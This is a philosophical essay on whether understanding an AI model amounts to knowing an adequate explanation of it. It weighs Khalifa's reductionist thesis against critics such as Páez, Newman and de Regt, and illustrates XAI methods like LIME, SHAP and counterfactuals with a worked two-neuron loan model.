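# Whether understanding an AI model amounts to having an adequate explanation of it

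## Opaque models, explanations and understanding: the terms of the question

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the research field that builds methods for making machine learning models and their decisions understandable to people. Most of these methods produce something their developers call an explanation. Philosophers of science disagree about how explanation relates to understanding, and some hold that scientific understanding is nothing more than knowing a correct explanation. For AI, the question is whether someone who has an adequate explanation of a model, or of one of its decisions, thereby understands it. Philosophers have answered both ways, and a fair part of their disagreement is about what the terms mean.

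### A model small enough to read

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers. During training, a computer runs the function on many examples, compares the outputs with the known results, and keeps changing the numbers until the outputs match the results closely enough. After that, the numbers stay fixed and the model turns new inputs into outputs.

The problem of opacity arises mainly with neural networks, which consist of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

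Take a bank that decides on loans with a network of two neurons:

score = max(0, income − debt) − 2 × max(0, debt − 2)

Income and debt are in the same unit, and the bank approves anyone who scores 1 or more. The first neuron computes how far income exceeds debt, and the second computes how far debt exceeds 2. The score is the first output minus twice the second. Applicant A has an income of 4 and a debt of 3, so both neurons output 1. The score is 1 − 2 = −1, and the bank refuses the loan.

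The loan model is about as simple as a network can be, and anyone can follow it without help. Lundberg and Lee (2017) remark in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. The loan model is therefore useful for working through the logic of an argument about explanation with actual numbers, but it can't show what it is like to face a model that nobody can follow.

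But it shows where the difficulty starts. Raising A's income from 4 to 5 raises the score by 1. The same raise for someone with an income of 1 and a debt of 3 leaves the score unchanged, because that person's income is still below the debt. The effect of income therefore depends on debt. In a large network, neurons feed into further layers of neurons, and the effect of changing one input depends on the values of all the others. A person can check the cases by hand when there are two neurons, but with millions of weights, they could have every weight printed out and still be unable to say how A's income affected the result.

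Size alone can make a model too hard to follow, even without these interactions. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) points out that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user can reasonably be expected to comprehend it, even if the individual weights are open to inspection. People can't follow other models because the owners keep them secret. A model is opaque if people cannot follow its route from input to output, whether because of its complexity or because it is secret. Opacity also depends partly on the user. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2019) notes that some fairly simple models are opaque only to users without the background to read them, and that a deep enough decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

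### What XAI methods deliver

People may want an explanation of a single output or of the whole model. A wants to know why the bank refused this application, while a regulator, or the bank itself before it uses the model, wants to know how the model treats applicants in general. XAI researchers call methods that give the first kind of explanation local and methods that give the second global, a distinction that Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024) set out in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*.

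A good answer about one needn't be a good answer about the other. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that features which matter to a model overall may not matter in a given case, and the loan model bears them out: the penalty for debt above 2 is half of the formula, yet it contributes nothing to the score of an applicant whose debt is 1. (Whether A would have repaid the loan is a different matter again. That is a question about A, and the model may be wrong about it.)

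Many XAI methods are post-hoc, meaning that researchers apply them to a trained model without changing it. The best known are feature attributions, which give each input a number for its part in one output. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, varies the input many times, records the model's output for each variant, gives more weight to the variants closest to the real case, and fits a short linear formula to the results. For a model that predicts flu, the user sees a few symptoms, with sneezing and headache counting towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counting against it. Near applicant A, such a fit gives income − 3 × debt + 4, so one more unit of debt lowers A's score by three points and one more unit of income raises it by one.

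Lundberg and Lee's SHAP explains an output by dividing its difference from the model's average output among the features. It uses a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among the players. SHAP brings in the features one at a time, records how far each one moves the output, and averages the results over all possible orders. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 5 and a debt of 1, and let that applicant's score of 4 stand in for the average score. Changing the income to A's 4 lowers the score by 1 point and changing the debt to A's 3 lowers it by 4, whichever comes first, giving A's score of −1. LIME therefore gives debt −3 and SHAP gives it −4. Neither is a miscalculation, because LIME measures the effect of small changes near A, while SHAP measures the effect of A's differences from the average applicant.

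Saliency maps do a similar job for images. One way to make such a map is to cover parts of the picture in turn and record which ones affect the output. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, mention classifiers that sort pictures of horses by a copyright watermark that such pictures often carry. A map that highlights the watermark makes this fault obvious. But they also note that if a map highlights a 20-year-old's teeth as the basis for the label "young adult", the viewer can't tell whether the whiteness or the smile mattered.

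A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the decision. For example, if A's debt had been 2, the score would have been 2 and the bank would have approved the loan. Other methods retrieve similar past cases from the training data, as a doctor might justify a treatment by citing earlier patients. In A's case, these methods would show a loan officer former applicants with about the same income and debt.

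A surrogate model is a simpler model that researchers build to imitate the opaque one, either across all cases or only near one case, as LIME's formula does near A. The rule "Approve anyone whose debt is at most 2 and refuse the rest" would be a crude surrogate for the whole loan model, since it decides some applicants' cases differently from the model.

All of these can work without examining the inside of the network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, by contrast, try to identify the internal parts of a network and the operations that produce its behaviour. They call a group of parts that work together a circuit. A mechanistic account of A's refusal would be that one neuron computed a surplus of 1, the other computed an excess debt of 1, and the last step doubled the excess and subtracted it from the surplus.

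### Explanation, truth and kinds of understanding

Philosophers divide an explanation into the explanandum, which is what someone wants explained, and the explanans, which is whatever does the explaining. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, the police explain a traffic accident by saying that the driver was speeding and the road was icy. The accident is the explanandum, and the speed and the ice make up the explanans. In A's case, the explanandum is the refusal. The LIME formula, the counterfactual and the account of the two neurons are all candidates for the explanans.

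A state or an explanation is factive if it requires its content to be true. Knowledge is the standard example, since nobody can know that a shop is open when it is shut, however good their reasons for believing it. Carl Hempel, whose work from the 1940s onwards set the terms of the modern debate about scientific explanation, likewise required the sentences that do the explaining (the explanans) to be true.

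Whether understanding requires truth is less clear. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, most authors take it as obvious that one can't understand why something happened on the basis of a falsehood. In the usual example, someone who blames an arsonist for a house fire that started in faulty wiring does not understand why the house burned down. Opinions divide much more over what it takes to understand a whole subject, where even experts hold some false beliefs.

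That difference in object separates two kinds of understanding. Understanding-why is understanding why one particular thing is so. Páez gives the example of a person who can repeat the often-heard claim that greenhouse gases are warming the Earth, but has no idea what would happen to temperatures after a huge volcanic eruption or if all human activity stopped. On his view, this person knows why the Earth is warming but doesn't understand why. Philosophers dispute whether there is such a gap between knowing why and understanding why, and much will depend on the answer. Objectual understanding is understanding a system or subject as a whole, through the way its parts depend on one another. A person who understands the New York subway this way can work out how closing a station will affect the rest of the network.

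Functional understanding means understanding what a thing is for and how its outputs vary with its inputs, without knowing its inner workings. In an example Páez takes from psychologists, an alarm clock beeps because a circuit has closed between the buzzer and the power source, and also because its owner set it to wake her at a certain hour. Someone who knows only about the owner's setting has a functional understanding of the beep. A loan officer is in much the same position if she has never seen the bank's formula but has tried enough incomes and debts on its computer to predict most refusals.

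The feeling of having understood is different from all of these. Hempel distrusted talk of understanding partly because a poor explanation can still satisfy people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) credits the philosopher Henk de Regt with clarifying the distinction. De Regt argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. If A leaves the bank content with what the loan officer said, that is not evidence that A understands the refusal.

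### The question and what hangs on it

Páez posed the question in 2019, starting from the philosopher Kareem Khalifa's claim that the theory of scientific explanation already captures everything philosophically relevant about scientific understanding. Páez writes that if this claim extends to AI, understanding a model or a decision "is simply a question of finding an adequate explanation for it". He holds that it extends to AI only if scientific explanations and AI-explanations (his term for the accounts that XAI methods deliver) share enough essential features to count as two species of one genus. His own answer is no. He does not dispute Khalifa's claim about science, but he denies that the two kinds of explanation share enough features for the claim to extend to AI.

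Some definitions of "explanation" inadvertently make the question trivial. Ribeiro and colleagues define explaining a prediction as presenting text or images that "provide qualitative understanding" of how the parts of the input relate to the prediction. On that definition, output that nobody understands is not an explanation, so the answer to Páez's question is yes by definition. Lundberg and Lee count any interpretable approximation of the original model as an explanation, which also builds understanding into the definition through the word "interpretable". Páez objects that if people call whatever helps an explanation, the word loses any definite meaning. His question has content only if "explanation" means roughly what philosophers of science mean by it, so that one can judge whether an explanation is adequate without first asking whether anybody understood it.

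The answer determines what XAI researchers should try to build. If understanding comes with an adequate explanation, they should work on better explanations and can take their standards from science. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) urges this for scientific uses of AI, where it says XAI's explanations should be truth-conducive and sensitive to the facts. It offers Hempel's model, in which a description of what is being explained follows logically from laws and particular circumstances.

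If the answer is no, that effort may be misdirected. Páez wants researchers to aim directly at understanding and use whatever objectively helps people understand, including simplified models that nobody takes to be literally true. In a later chapter, *Axe the X in XAI*, he proposes dropping the disputed word and speaking of "understandable AI". Abbass, Crockett and colleagues (2024) made the same switch in the title of an editorial, *From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI) to Understandable Artificial Intelligence (uAI)*.

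The difference has practical consequences for the bank. Longo and colleagues report that a bank which turns down a loan application must be able to give the customer a clear and understandable reason, and they cite rules in the United States and the European Union. Suppose the bank writes to A that a debt of 3 pulled the score down to −1, and suppose the letter is correct and adequately explains the refusal. If Khalifa's claim holds and carries over to AI, the bank only has to make sure that A knows what the letter says. If it doesn't, A might know what the letter says and still not understand the refusal. The bank would then have to find out whether A can use the explanation, for instance to work out what the decision would be after paying off a third of the debt.

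## What the reductionist thesis claims and what would refute it

The view that understanding needs no theory of its own predates Khalifa's defence of it. Hempel and Wesley Salmon, another theorist of scientific explanation, regarded understanding as a by-product of explanation. According to Páez, they held that once philosophers have an adequate account of explanation, they can leave any remaining questions about understanding to psychologists. Salmon wrote that understanding "results from our ability to fashion scientific explanations". De Regt's *The Epistemic Value of Understanding* (2009) calls this the objectivist view and names Hempel and the philosopher J. D. Trout as defenders.

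Other philosophers came to think that a person can have an explanation and still be unable to use it, so they developed theories of understanding based mainly on abilities. The epistemologist Christoph Kelp calls these philosophers manipulationists and the opposing camp explanationists.

### Khalifa's thesis of 2012

Khalifa sided with the explanationists in *Inaugurating Understanding or Repackaging Explanation?* (2012). He argued that older ideas about explanation could replace the three most developed of the new theories, by Stephen Grimm, by de Regt, and by de Regt with Dennis Dieks. His general thesis, which Páez calls reductionist, is that the epistemology of scientific explanation already captures, without loss, "any philosophically relevant ideas about scientific understanding".

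The word "epistemology" matters here because Khalifa identifies understanding with knowledge of an explanation. Understanding can't be identical to the explanation itself, since understanding is a mental state and an explanation is not. If the bank keeps a correct explanation of A's refusal in a drawer, nobody understands the refusal until somebody reads it. Páez's paraphrase, on which understanding a decision is simply a question of finding an adequate explanation, is harmless as long as readers remember that someone also has to know the explanation.

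Khalifa gives the details in *EMU Defended*, a reply to Mark Newman's *EMU and inference* (2013). (EMU is short for the explanatory model of understanding.) As a first approximation, a person understands why p if and only if there is some q such that the person knows that q explains p. Spelled out, the person must know

- that the explanans is true,
- that the explanandum is true, and
- for some link l, that l is the correct explanatory link between them.

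A full explanans for A's refusal consists of the income of 4, the debt of 3, the formula and the pass mark of 1. The link between these facts and the refusal depends on one's theory of explanation. For Hempel the link is deduction, because it follows from these facts that A scores −1 and fails. For someone who thinks that explanations cite causes, the link is that the debt made a difference to the result. Khalifa claims that whichever theory of explanation turns out to be right, that theory and a theory of how people know explanations together give philosophers everything they need to say about understanding.

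He is also more cautious about the three conditions than his critics tend to assume. He says he is agnostic about whether they are accurate, and he calls them a foil, "not the final word". He thinks anyone who wants a separate theory of understanding has the burden of proving what would be missing without one.

A critic could refute the thesis with an example of someone who knows a correct explanation but doesn't understand, or of someone who understands without knowing a correct explanation. Either example would contradict the "if and only if" in the thesis.

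Khalifa argues that the fact that understanding takes skill does not establish a case of the first kind, because knowledge takes skill too. Seeing that something is so takes working eyesight, and inferring it takes some competence at inference. He therefore adds the thesis that nobody needs any special ability to understand why p, beyond the reliable abilities by which people come to know a correct explanation of it. These are abilities to tell correct explanations from incorrect ones, which may mean designing and reading experiments in one setting and weighing the simplicity and scope of rival theories in another.

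This addition makes the thesis harder to refute, perhaps too hard. If a defender can declare any ability that matters to understanding part of knowing the explanation, nothing could count against the thesis. As a safeguard, Khalifa says philosophers can identify the abilities explanatory knowledge requires by comparing theories of knowledge with a broad inventory of scientific explanations, without consulting any account of understanding. A fair test of the thesis has to identify those abilities in this way.

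### Ranking people by how well they understand

The 2012 conditions determine whether a person understands, while Khalifa's *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* (2017) is mostly about how well they understand. The book covers understanding why something in the empirical world is so, and leaves out such things as understanding German or how to play the trumpet. In one chapter, Khalifa argues that objectual understanding adds nothing important to understanding-why. His running example is Susan, a leading atmospheric physicist, and her first-year student Bill. Both understand why the sky is blue, but Susan understands it better.

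Khalifa uses two principles to compare how well people understand why p, and both hold other things being equal. According to the Nexus Principle, a person understands why p better than someone else if she has a more complete grasp of the correct explanations of p and of the relations between them. Khalifa calls these explanations and their relations the explanatory nexus of p. According to the Scientific Knowledge Principle, a person understands better if her grasp of the nexus is closer to scientific knowledge.

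A correct explanation must meet four conditions. The explanandum (what is being explained) must be at least approximately true. The explanans (what explains it) must make a difference to the explanandum, which Khalifa mostly takes to mean that the outcome would have been different without the explanans. The explanans must also satisfy one's reasonable demands about what exists, so a realist can require it to be approximately true. The explanation must also suit the discipline and the question.

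A's refusal has a small nexus, and we can write most of it down. A's debt of 3 made a difference, because the bank would have approved the loan at any debt up to 2⅓. A's income of 4 also made a difference, because an income of 6 would have been enough. The debt lowered the score in two ways, by shrinking the surplus and by triggering the penalty. Without the penalty, A would have passed with a score of exactly 1. Anyone who knows all this understands the refusal better than someone who knows only that the debt was too high.

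Khalifa's other principle uses the notion of scientific knowledge of an explanation. A person has this knowledge if her belief in the explanation is safe, meaning roughly that it could not easily have been wrong, and is safe because she reached it by scientific explanatory evaluation. In such an evaluation, according to Petri Ylikoski's review of the book (2019), the person considers several plausible explanations, compares them using the best scientific methods and evidence, and lets the comparison guide her beliefs.

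Suppose a loan officer wonders whether the bank turns down everyone with an income below 5. She enters an application with an income of 4 and a debt of 1. It scores 3 and passes, so she drops that explanation. If she then varies the debt in the same way, her belief that A's debt was to blame rests on a comparison, while A believes the same thing because it was in the letter. In their review of *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, Henk de Regt and Anna Höhl note that on Khalifa's account, taking an expert's word for an explanation doesn't amount to scientific understanding, and they count this in the account's favour.

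Minimal understanding, at the bottom of the scale, requires only that a person believes that q explains why p, and that this is approximately true. Galli (2023) lists this demand for a correct explanation, called the "Explanatory Floor", as one of the model's three main principles. Ideal understanding, at the top, is understanding that nobody could improve on. The context determines how close to the ideal someone must come before we can say outright that she understands. Khalifa says that he understands why his car moves if the standard is a driver's, since he can work the pedal, but not if it is a mechanic's. Similarly, A might understand the refusal well enough to reapply but not nearly well enough to challenge the formula in court.

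Since 2012, the minimum requirement for understanding has dropped from knowledge to correct belief, while the requirements for a high degree of understanding have become very demanding. Páez (2019) quotes only the 2012 thesis. If the later model is right, someone minimally understands an AI decision once she finds an adequate explanation of it and believes that explanation. To understand the decision well, she would need many more explanations and would have to check them against their rivals.

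One can accept the scale but reject the reduction, as Wei (2026) does in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*. The paper turns the scale into a formal logic, with numbered levels of understanding and a symbol for "understands why better than", but holds that understanding is more than knowledge. In the earlier logic that Wei extends, understanding why something is so requires both an explanation of it and an explanation of why that explanation works. It isn't obvious that this is a problem for Khalifa, since a person can know the second explanation too.

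### Explanation plus something else

Michael Strevens agrees with Khalifa that nobody understands a phenomenon without an explanation, but he doesn't think that knowing one is enough. Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, defends what he calls the simple view: to have scientific understanding of a phenomenon is to grasp a correct scientific explanation of it. (His word is "correct" rather than "true" because he wants to make room for idealized models.)

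Strevens thinks that grasping an explanation takes more than knowing it. He supposes that Newton's theory of gravity is right and imagines someone who knows its laws and has heard from a reliable source that they entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion. She knows every part of a correct explanation and knows that the parts fit together. But if she has no idea how Kepler's laws follow, Strevens thinks she doesn't understand them. A would be in the same position if the bank's letter gave the formula and the score and A took it on trust that the formula yields the score.

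Strevens has no theory of what grasping is. He describes it as direct apprehension and says that the question of its nature may be the deepest in all philosophy, so the simple view is incomplete where it differs from Khalifa's. He does reject the popular idea that grasping is the ability to construct explanations, arguing that people can understand the tides even if they could never have put together the explanation from gravitational physics themselves. That ability has more to do with understanding a theory. Historians understand the phlogiston theory of combustion because they can work out what it would explain if it were true, but the chemists who believed it did not understand combustion.

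De Regt does make understanding depend on ability. On his contextual theory, scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that draws on an intelligible theory, is internally consistent and fits the evidence. Intelligibility is the value scientists place on the qualities that make a theory easy for them to use, so a theory may be intelligible to one group and not to another with different skills. Scientists pass De Regt's test for intelligibility if they can recognize the theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Passing is sufficient to show that the theory is intelligible to them, but may not be necessary. The loan officer passes a similar test if she can say, without working out a score, that a large debt counts against an applicant twice.

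He defends the requirement by arguing that scientists must build a model connecting a theory to a phenomenon before the theory can explain it. To build the model, they have to judge which idealizations and approximations to make, and they can't judge well unless they know how to work with the theory.

*Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026), the latest statement of the view, compares nine disciplines from theoretical physics to psychology. It reports that researchers in fields such as neuroscience and psychology often build explanatory models with little help from a fundamental theory, and therefore suggests requiring an intelligible representation of the phenomenon instead of an intelligible theory. The idea comes from a 2025 proposal by Khalifa, one of the theory's main critics, and Daniel Kostić, a co-author of the 2026 paper. The revision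 also makes the theory easier to apply to AI. Nobody has a fundamental theory from which to derive what a particular network does with a loan application, but surrogate models and circuit diagrams are representations, and we can ask whether a given user finds them intelligible.

Strevens and de Regt both hold that understanding requires an explanation, so neither offers a case of understanding without one. They disagree with Khalifa about whether a person could know the explanation and still fail to understand.

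### The four-year-old and the aircraft wing

Newman imagines such a person when he describes explaining to his four-year-old daughter why planes fly. He tells her that the shape of the wing makes the air underneath move more slowly than the air on top, and that the slower air exerts more pressure, which makes flight possible. She knows what the words mean, can memorize the sentences, and believes them because she trusts her father. Newman concludes that she knows the explanation, but when he asks her how a hang-glider stays up, she stares at him blankly.

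Newman's philosophy students have forgotten most of their physics, but they see that pressure is a force and that more force from below pushes the wing up. They can apply the same idea to hang-gliders. Some students who have taken more physics can also work out what would happen if the wing were twice as large. Newman thinks understanding the explanation doesn't require this, and he faults de Regt and Grimm for demanding it. He argues that his daughter and the philosophy students know the same explanation, but only the students understand it, because they can infer the lift from the pressure. He calls this ability know-how and would rewrite Khalifa's last condition to require that a person know *how* l links the explanans to the explanandum.

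If Khalifa sticks to knowledge of propositions, he can't distinguish the daughter from the students. But if he also includes the students' skill, he needs a theory of that skill, which is the sort of theory he had called redundant.

Khalifa replies that the students know more propositions than the child. They know that a pressure difference explains why both planes and hang-gliders fly. Even if the child could explain as many things, the students would still know more about the link between the pressure difference and flight, namely which properties of the wing and the air are responsible for it. If that isn't enough, Khalifa can appeal to the students' ability to identify the causes that stay the same across different kinds of winged flight. Philosophers of explanation have already written at length about why explanations should identify such causes.

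The appeal to extra propositions is weaker than it looks, because a child with a good memory can learn those too. Her father can tell her about hang-gliders and then about forces, and she will repeat it all, but however many sentences he adds, she may not see how they fit together. A could likewise memorize that a surplus of 1 minus twice an excess debt of 1 gives −1, and still not know what would happen to another applicant with an income of 6 and a debt of 4.

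The appeal to abilities is better, but if knowing the explanation requires the students' ability, then Newman's four-year-old daughter doesn't know it. That conflicts with the ordinary view that people can learn things from someone they have good reason to trust. Khalifa can avoid this conflict with his 2017 model, on which she has minimal understanding and the students have more. But this defends the thesis only if we accept that she understands, a little, why planes fly, which Newman does not accept.

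### Objections to the 2017 model

De Regt and Höhl object to this minimum. A person can have minimal understanding without having evaluated any explanation, while Khalifa's standard for scientific knowledge is very high, and they think this contrast makes it easy for him to devalue understanding. He could answer that he meant "minimal" literally and that few contexts would let us say outright that such a person understands. But where the minimum lies matters in a bank, because if a single correct belief about the debt counts as some understanding of the refusal, a bank that owes its customers some understanding can provide it in one sentence.

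Khalifa tries to give the minimum more substance. He argues that to believe q explains p, a person needs the concept of explanation, and that nobody has that concept without being able to answer what-if questions. De Regt and Höhl find this implausible. A student may believe her professor's explanation of an electric circuit without knowing what would happen if someone replaced one of the LEDs with a resistor.

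The example isn't decisive, because the student can presumably answer some easier question, such as what would happen if someone took out the battery, and Khalifa could say that this is enough. Someone who can't answer any such question is a harder case for him, because he would have to say that she doesn't believe the explanation at all, even if she sincerely repeats it and would bet on it.

De Regt and Höhl also complain that Khalifa sets grasping aside without argument. Khalifa calls "grasping" a mysterious buzzword and uses it as a placeholder for states closer to or further from scientific knowledge. De Regt and Höhl reply that this assumes there is nothing interesting about grasping, and that neuroscience or cognitive psychology might show otherwise. The charge as stated seems to me too strong, since their own review reports that Khalifa examines the accounts of grasping by Duncan Pritchard,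 Alison Hills and Grimm and argues that each proposed ability is either redundant or more than understanding needs. But refuting three accounts doesn't rule out others, so their point about neuroscience and cognitive psychology stands.

The two sides interpret a case from particle physics differently. James Bjorken had found mathematical scaling laws for the results of scattering experiments. Khalifa grants that the laws explained the results, but says they gave too little understanding because the underlying microphysics was missing and the evidence was limited. Richard Feynman then supplied the microphysics by treating the particles as made up of smaller parts, later identified with quarks, and physicists tested his model against its rivals. The model was easy to visualize and reason with, but Khalifa thinks this mattered only because it helped with the testing. De Regt and Höhl think this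 does little justice to the physicists of the time, one of whom complained that "nobody seems to understand what this scaling means". The history can't settle the dispute, because Feynman's model gave physicists a better explanation and a more usable one at the same time.

Ylikoski thinks the received view can survive his objections, but he finds Khalifa's book too abstract. Khalifa says little about what explanations are, so that readers can fill in whichever theory they prefer, and Ylikoski thinks a shallow theory of explanation can only give a thin theory of understanding. This is a serious limitation when applying the thesis to AI, because people who argue about whether a heat map or a surrogate model explains a network disagree about what counts as an explanation, which Khalifa leaves open.

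### From science to AI

Páez mostly stays out of this dispute, though in a footnote he sides with the epistemologists who deny that understanding-why is just knowledge of causes. He presents his case as holding even if the thesis is true of science. Extending the thesis from science to AI requires the premise that AI-explanations and scientific explanations are two species of one genus. Páez doesn't say how many essential features they must share, but he says that if the premise held, the task would be to find in AI-explanations the features that allow scientific explanations to produce understanding. So similarities and differences that have nothing to do with understanding shouldn't count for much.

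Páez attacks this premise. If he succeeds, the argument from science fails, but its conclusion, that to understand a model is to know an adequate explanation of it, might still be true, because understanding a model may depend on its own kind of explanation. To refute the conclusion, someone has to show that people understand models without knowing any explanation of them, or know the explanations without understanding the models. Páez attempts the first in the rest of his paper, arguing that simplified models, examples and hands-on manipulation can produce understanding. A defender who establishes that the two kinds of explanation belong together still has to answer Newman's case of the daughter.

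### Three possible verdicts

Suppose the bank replaces its two-neuron model with a network of several million weights. The loan officer can't read the new model, but she has counterfactuals, a surrogate model and LIME's formulas. After two years, she predicts most decisions correctly and gives applicants good advice. Does she understand why the network refuses the people it does?

She might understand the refusals if the thesis holds and explanations are available. Her tools, or better ones that researchers have yet to build, would give her correct explanations of the refusals, and she would understand the refusals to the extent that she knew those explanations. Any gap in her understanding would be a gap in explanatory knowledge, which XAI researchers could close by finding more accurate and complete explanations.

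If the thesis holds and no explanation is available, nobody understands the network's decisions, including her. Her tools help her predict the decisions and may make her feel, wrongly, that she understands them. The bank then can't meet a demand for understanding by improving its letters. It has to find a way to explain the model, use a simpler one, or admit that it is acting on decisions nobody understands.

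Alternatively, the officer might understand the decisions even though neither she nor anyone else has an explanation of them, in which case the thesis fails for AI. Páez thinks people who use a good simplified model have this kind of understanding, but he would not say the same of someone with a merely functional understanding.

Páez argues that because nobody can find explanations in the traditional sense for opaque models, we should question whether understanding depends on explanation. Someone more confident of the thesis can conclude from the same premise that nobody understands these models. To decide between them, we need an independent reason to say that the officer does or doesn't understand, such as how well she answers what-if questions about applicants unlike any she has seen. Even if she answers them well, a defender of the thesis may say that she has an explanation she can't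 put into words, which is close to how Khalifa and Strevens answer the philosopher Peter Lipton's proposed cases of understanding without explanation.

The verdict therefore depends heavily on what counts as an explanation. A definition loose enough to cover anything that helps the officer would make the thesis trivially true. But if only a complete and literally true account of every weight counts, then by that standard hardly anyone has ever explained anything complicated, in AI or elsewhere. The standard has to fall between these extremes, and both sides have to agree on it before they look at what the officer can do.

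## Whether explanations of AI models are scientific explanations

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about what counts as an explanation, so their theories give both sides of the debate about AI an independent standard. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) apply four of these theories to neural networks and conclude that all four fit. If they are right, explanations of networks are the same kind of thing as scientific explanations, and Páez's reason for refusing to extend Khalifa's thesis to AI fails. Páez replied in *Axe the X in XAI* that none of the four theories fits.

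*What is Interpretability?* discusses a network that judges breast density in mammograms, which matters because dense tissue raises the risk of cancer. Researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital trained the 18-layer network on 41,479 mammograms and tested it on 8,977 others. It agreed with expert radiologists 77% of the time when choosing among four grades of density, and 87% when only separating dense tissue from the rest.

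Erasmus and colleagues think that such a network is explainable even if nobody can follow it. They argue that on each of the four theories, an explanation depends on a certain relation between explanans and explanandum, such as deduction, and that a long explanans can stand in that relation as well as a short one. They conclude that adding complexity to an explanation doesn't make the phenomenon less explainable, and call this the indefeasibility thesis. The added complexity may well make the explanation harder to understand, however. AI researchers often say that accurate models tend to be less explainable, but on this view they should say "less understandable". A defender of Khalifa's thesis can therefore take the premise about explanations from Erasmus and colleagues, but gets little further support from them, since they also hold that people can explain things they don't understand.

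Páez thinks the claim made by Erasmus and colleagues is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" means whatever in the world produces the output, as some philosophers use the word, because then every output has an explanation whether or not anyone knows it. Erasmus and colleagues don't want to rely on this meaning, since people who call for explainable AI want an account that somebody can give them. The dispute is therefore about whether somebody can always give a true account of why a network produced its output, which Páez denies.

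### Deducing the refusal

Hempel's deductive-nomological model requires that the explanandum follow from the explanans by a sound deductive argument, and that the explanans contain at least one law of nature, or something like a law, without which the argument would fail. Erasmus and colleagues give the example of a steel ball that moves on a flat table because magnets attract all ferrous metals and somebody has brought a magnet close to it.

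To explain one of the mammogram network's classifications in this way, they would list the architecture, all the weights and the numbers that encode the image, add the rule that the network chooses the most probable class, and calculate the result. For applicant A, the whole derivation takes four lines:

1. For any income and debt, the model's score is max(0, income − debt) − 2 × max(0, debt − 2), and the bank approves an application if and only if the score is at least 1.
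2. A has an income of 4 and a debt of 3.
3. A's score is therefore max(0, 1) − 2 × max(0, 1) = −1.
4. Since −1 is less than 1, the bank refuses the loan.

For a network with millions of weights, the first line of the deduction would have millions of terms, but every step would still be arithmetic, and a computer carries out all those steps whenever it runs the model. Erasmus and colleagues are right that length makes no difference to the deduction.

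The condition about laws is harder for them to meet. Hempel did not accept a summary of finitely many particular facts as a law, and Páez objects that a description of a trained model is such a summary, a long conjunction of statements about individual weights. He overstates this, because line 1 applies to every possible applicant, including people who will never apply. Páez himself writes earlier in the chapter that a model's infinitely many input-output pairs make it more like a law of nature than a singular fact. His stronger objection is that a model is a custom-made artefact with a single purpose. Hempel wanted laws that don't mention particular things, and line 1 is about one bank's model, much as "all the coins in Ann's pocket are silver" is about one pocket.

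A defender could drop the reference to the bank and say that any device that carries out this formula gives −1 for an income of 4 and a debt of 3. That statement is general, but it is true by arithmetic alone, whereas Hempel's laws are empirical. The empirical laws at work in the bank's computer are those of electronics, and the derivation doesn't mention them. So the derivation is deductive but not clearly nomological. This probably shouldn't count for much, though, because Páez wanted to know whether AI-explanations have the features that let scientific explanations produce understanding, and a premise about transistors wouldn't help anybody understand A's refusal.

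A worse problem, which doesn't concern laws, is that an argument can entail a fact without explaining it. Suppose the loan officer knows the formula, A's income of 4 and A's score of −1, but not A's debt. With an income of 4, any debt up to 2 would give a score of at least 2, and any debt above 4 would give a score below −4. Between 2 and 4 the score is 8 − 3 × debt, which equals −1 only if the debt is 3. The formula, income and score therefore entail that A owes 3. This argument is as valid as the original and uses the same lawlike premise, but it doesn't explain why A owes 3, which might be because of a car loan.

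Philosophers illustrate this problem with a flagpole, whose height anyone can deduce from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, although the shadow doesn't explain the height. The problem is one reason few philosophers still accept Hempel's model. (Páez says in a footnote that people now regard the model as a museum piece, and that he is setting the old objections aside.) Erasmus and colleagues mention this asymmetry as a known challenge and say that James Woodward's theory may help with it. On Woodward's theory, an explanation shows how the outcome would change if certain factors changed. If A paid off a third of the debt, the score would rise to 2, but if a clerk overwrote the score with a 2, A would still owe 3. So the debt explains the score, and not the reverse. But Erasmus and colleagues don't use Woodward's theory to test whether something is explainable, because it also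 covers whether one explanation is deeper or more satisfying than another. Their own test therefore can't rule out the backward derivation. A bank that can deduce a decision from the weights hasn't thereby shown that it can explain the decision.

Erasmus and colleagues are similarly tolerant of irrelevant premises. A standard example is a magician who hexes some salt and then explains that it dissolved in water because it was hexed salt. They say that adding the hex to a proper explanation makes it worse, but it is still an explanation. A full list of a model's weights may likewise include many that make no difference to the case at hand.

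Some XAI researchers have dealt with the irrelevant inputs, though not the irrelevant weights. Mattioli and colleagues describe logic-based methods, known as formal XAI, that look for a smallest set of input values that guarantees the decision whatever the other values are. For an applicant with an income of ½, the income alone is enough, because the score can't rise above ½ at any debt. For A, neither value is enough alone. An applicant with A's income of 4 would pass with a debt of 1, and one with A's debt of 3 would pass with an income of 6, so the explanation has to cite both. These are deductive explanations that a customer could read. They never "explain" a debt by a score, because they always run from inputs to output, but the researchers chose that direction and Hempel's conditions don't require it.

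### Who can check the premises

Hempel also required an explanation's premises to be true. In 2019, Páez argued that nobody can meet this requirement for opaque models because we lack access to their inner workings. In *Axe the X in XAI*, he adds that we have no direct access to a network's hidden layers, the ones between input and output, and therefore cannot verify the weights.

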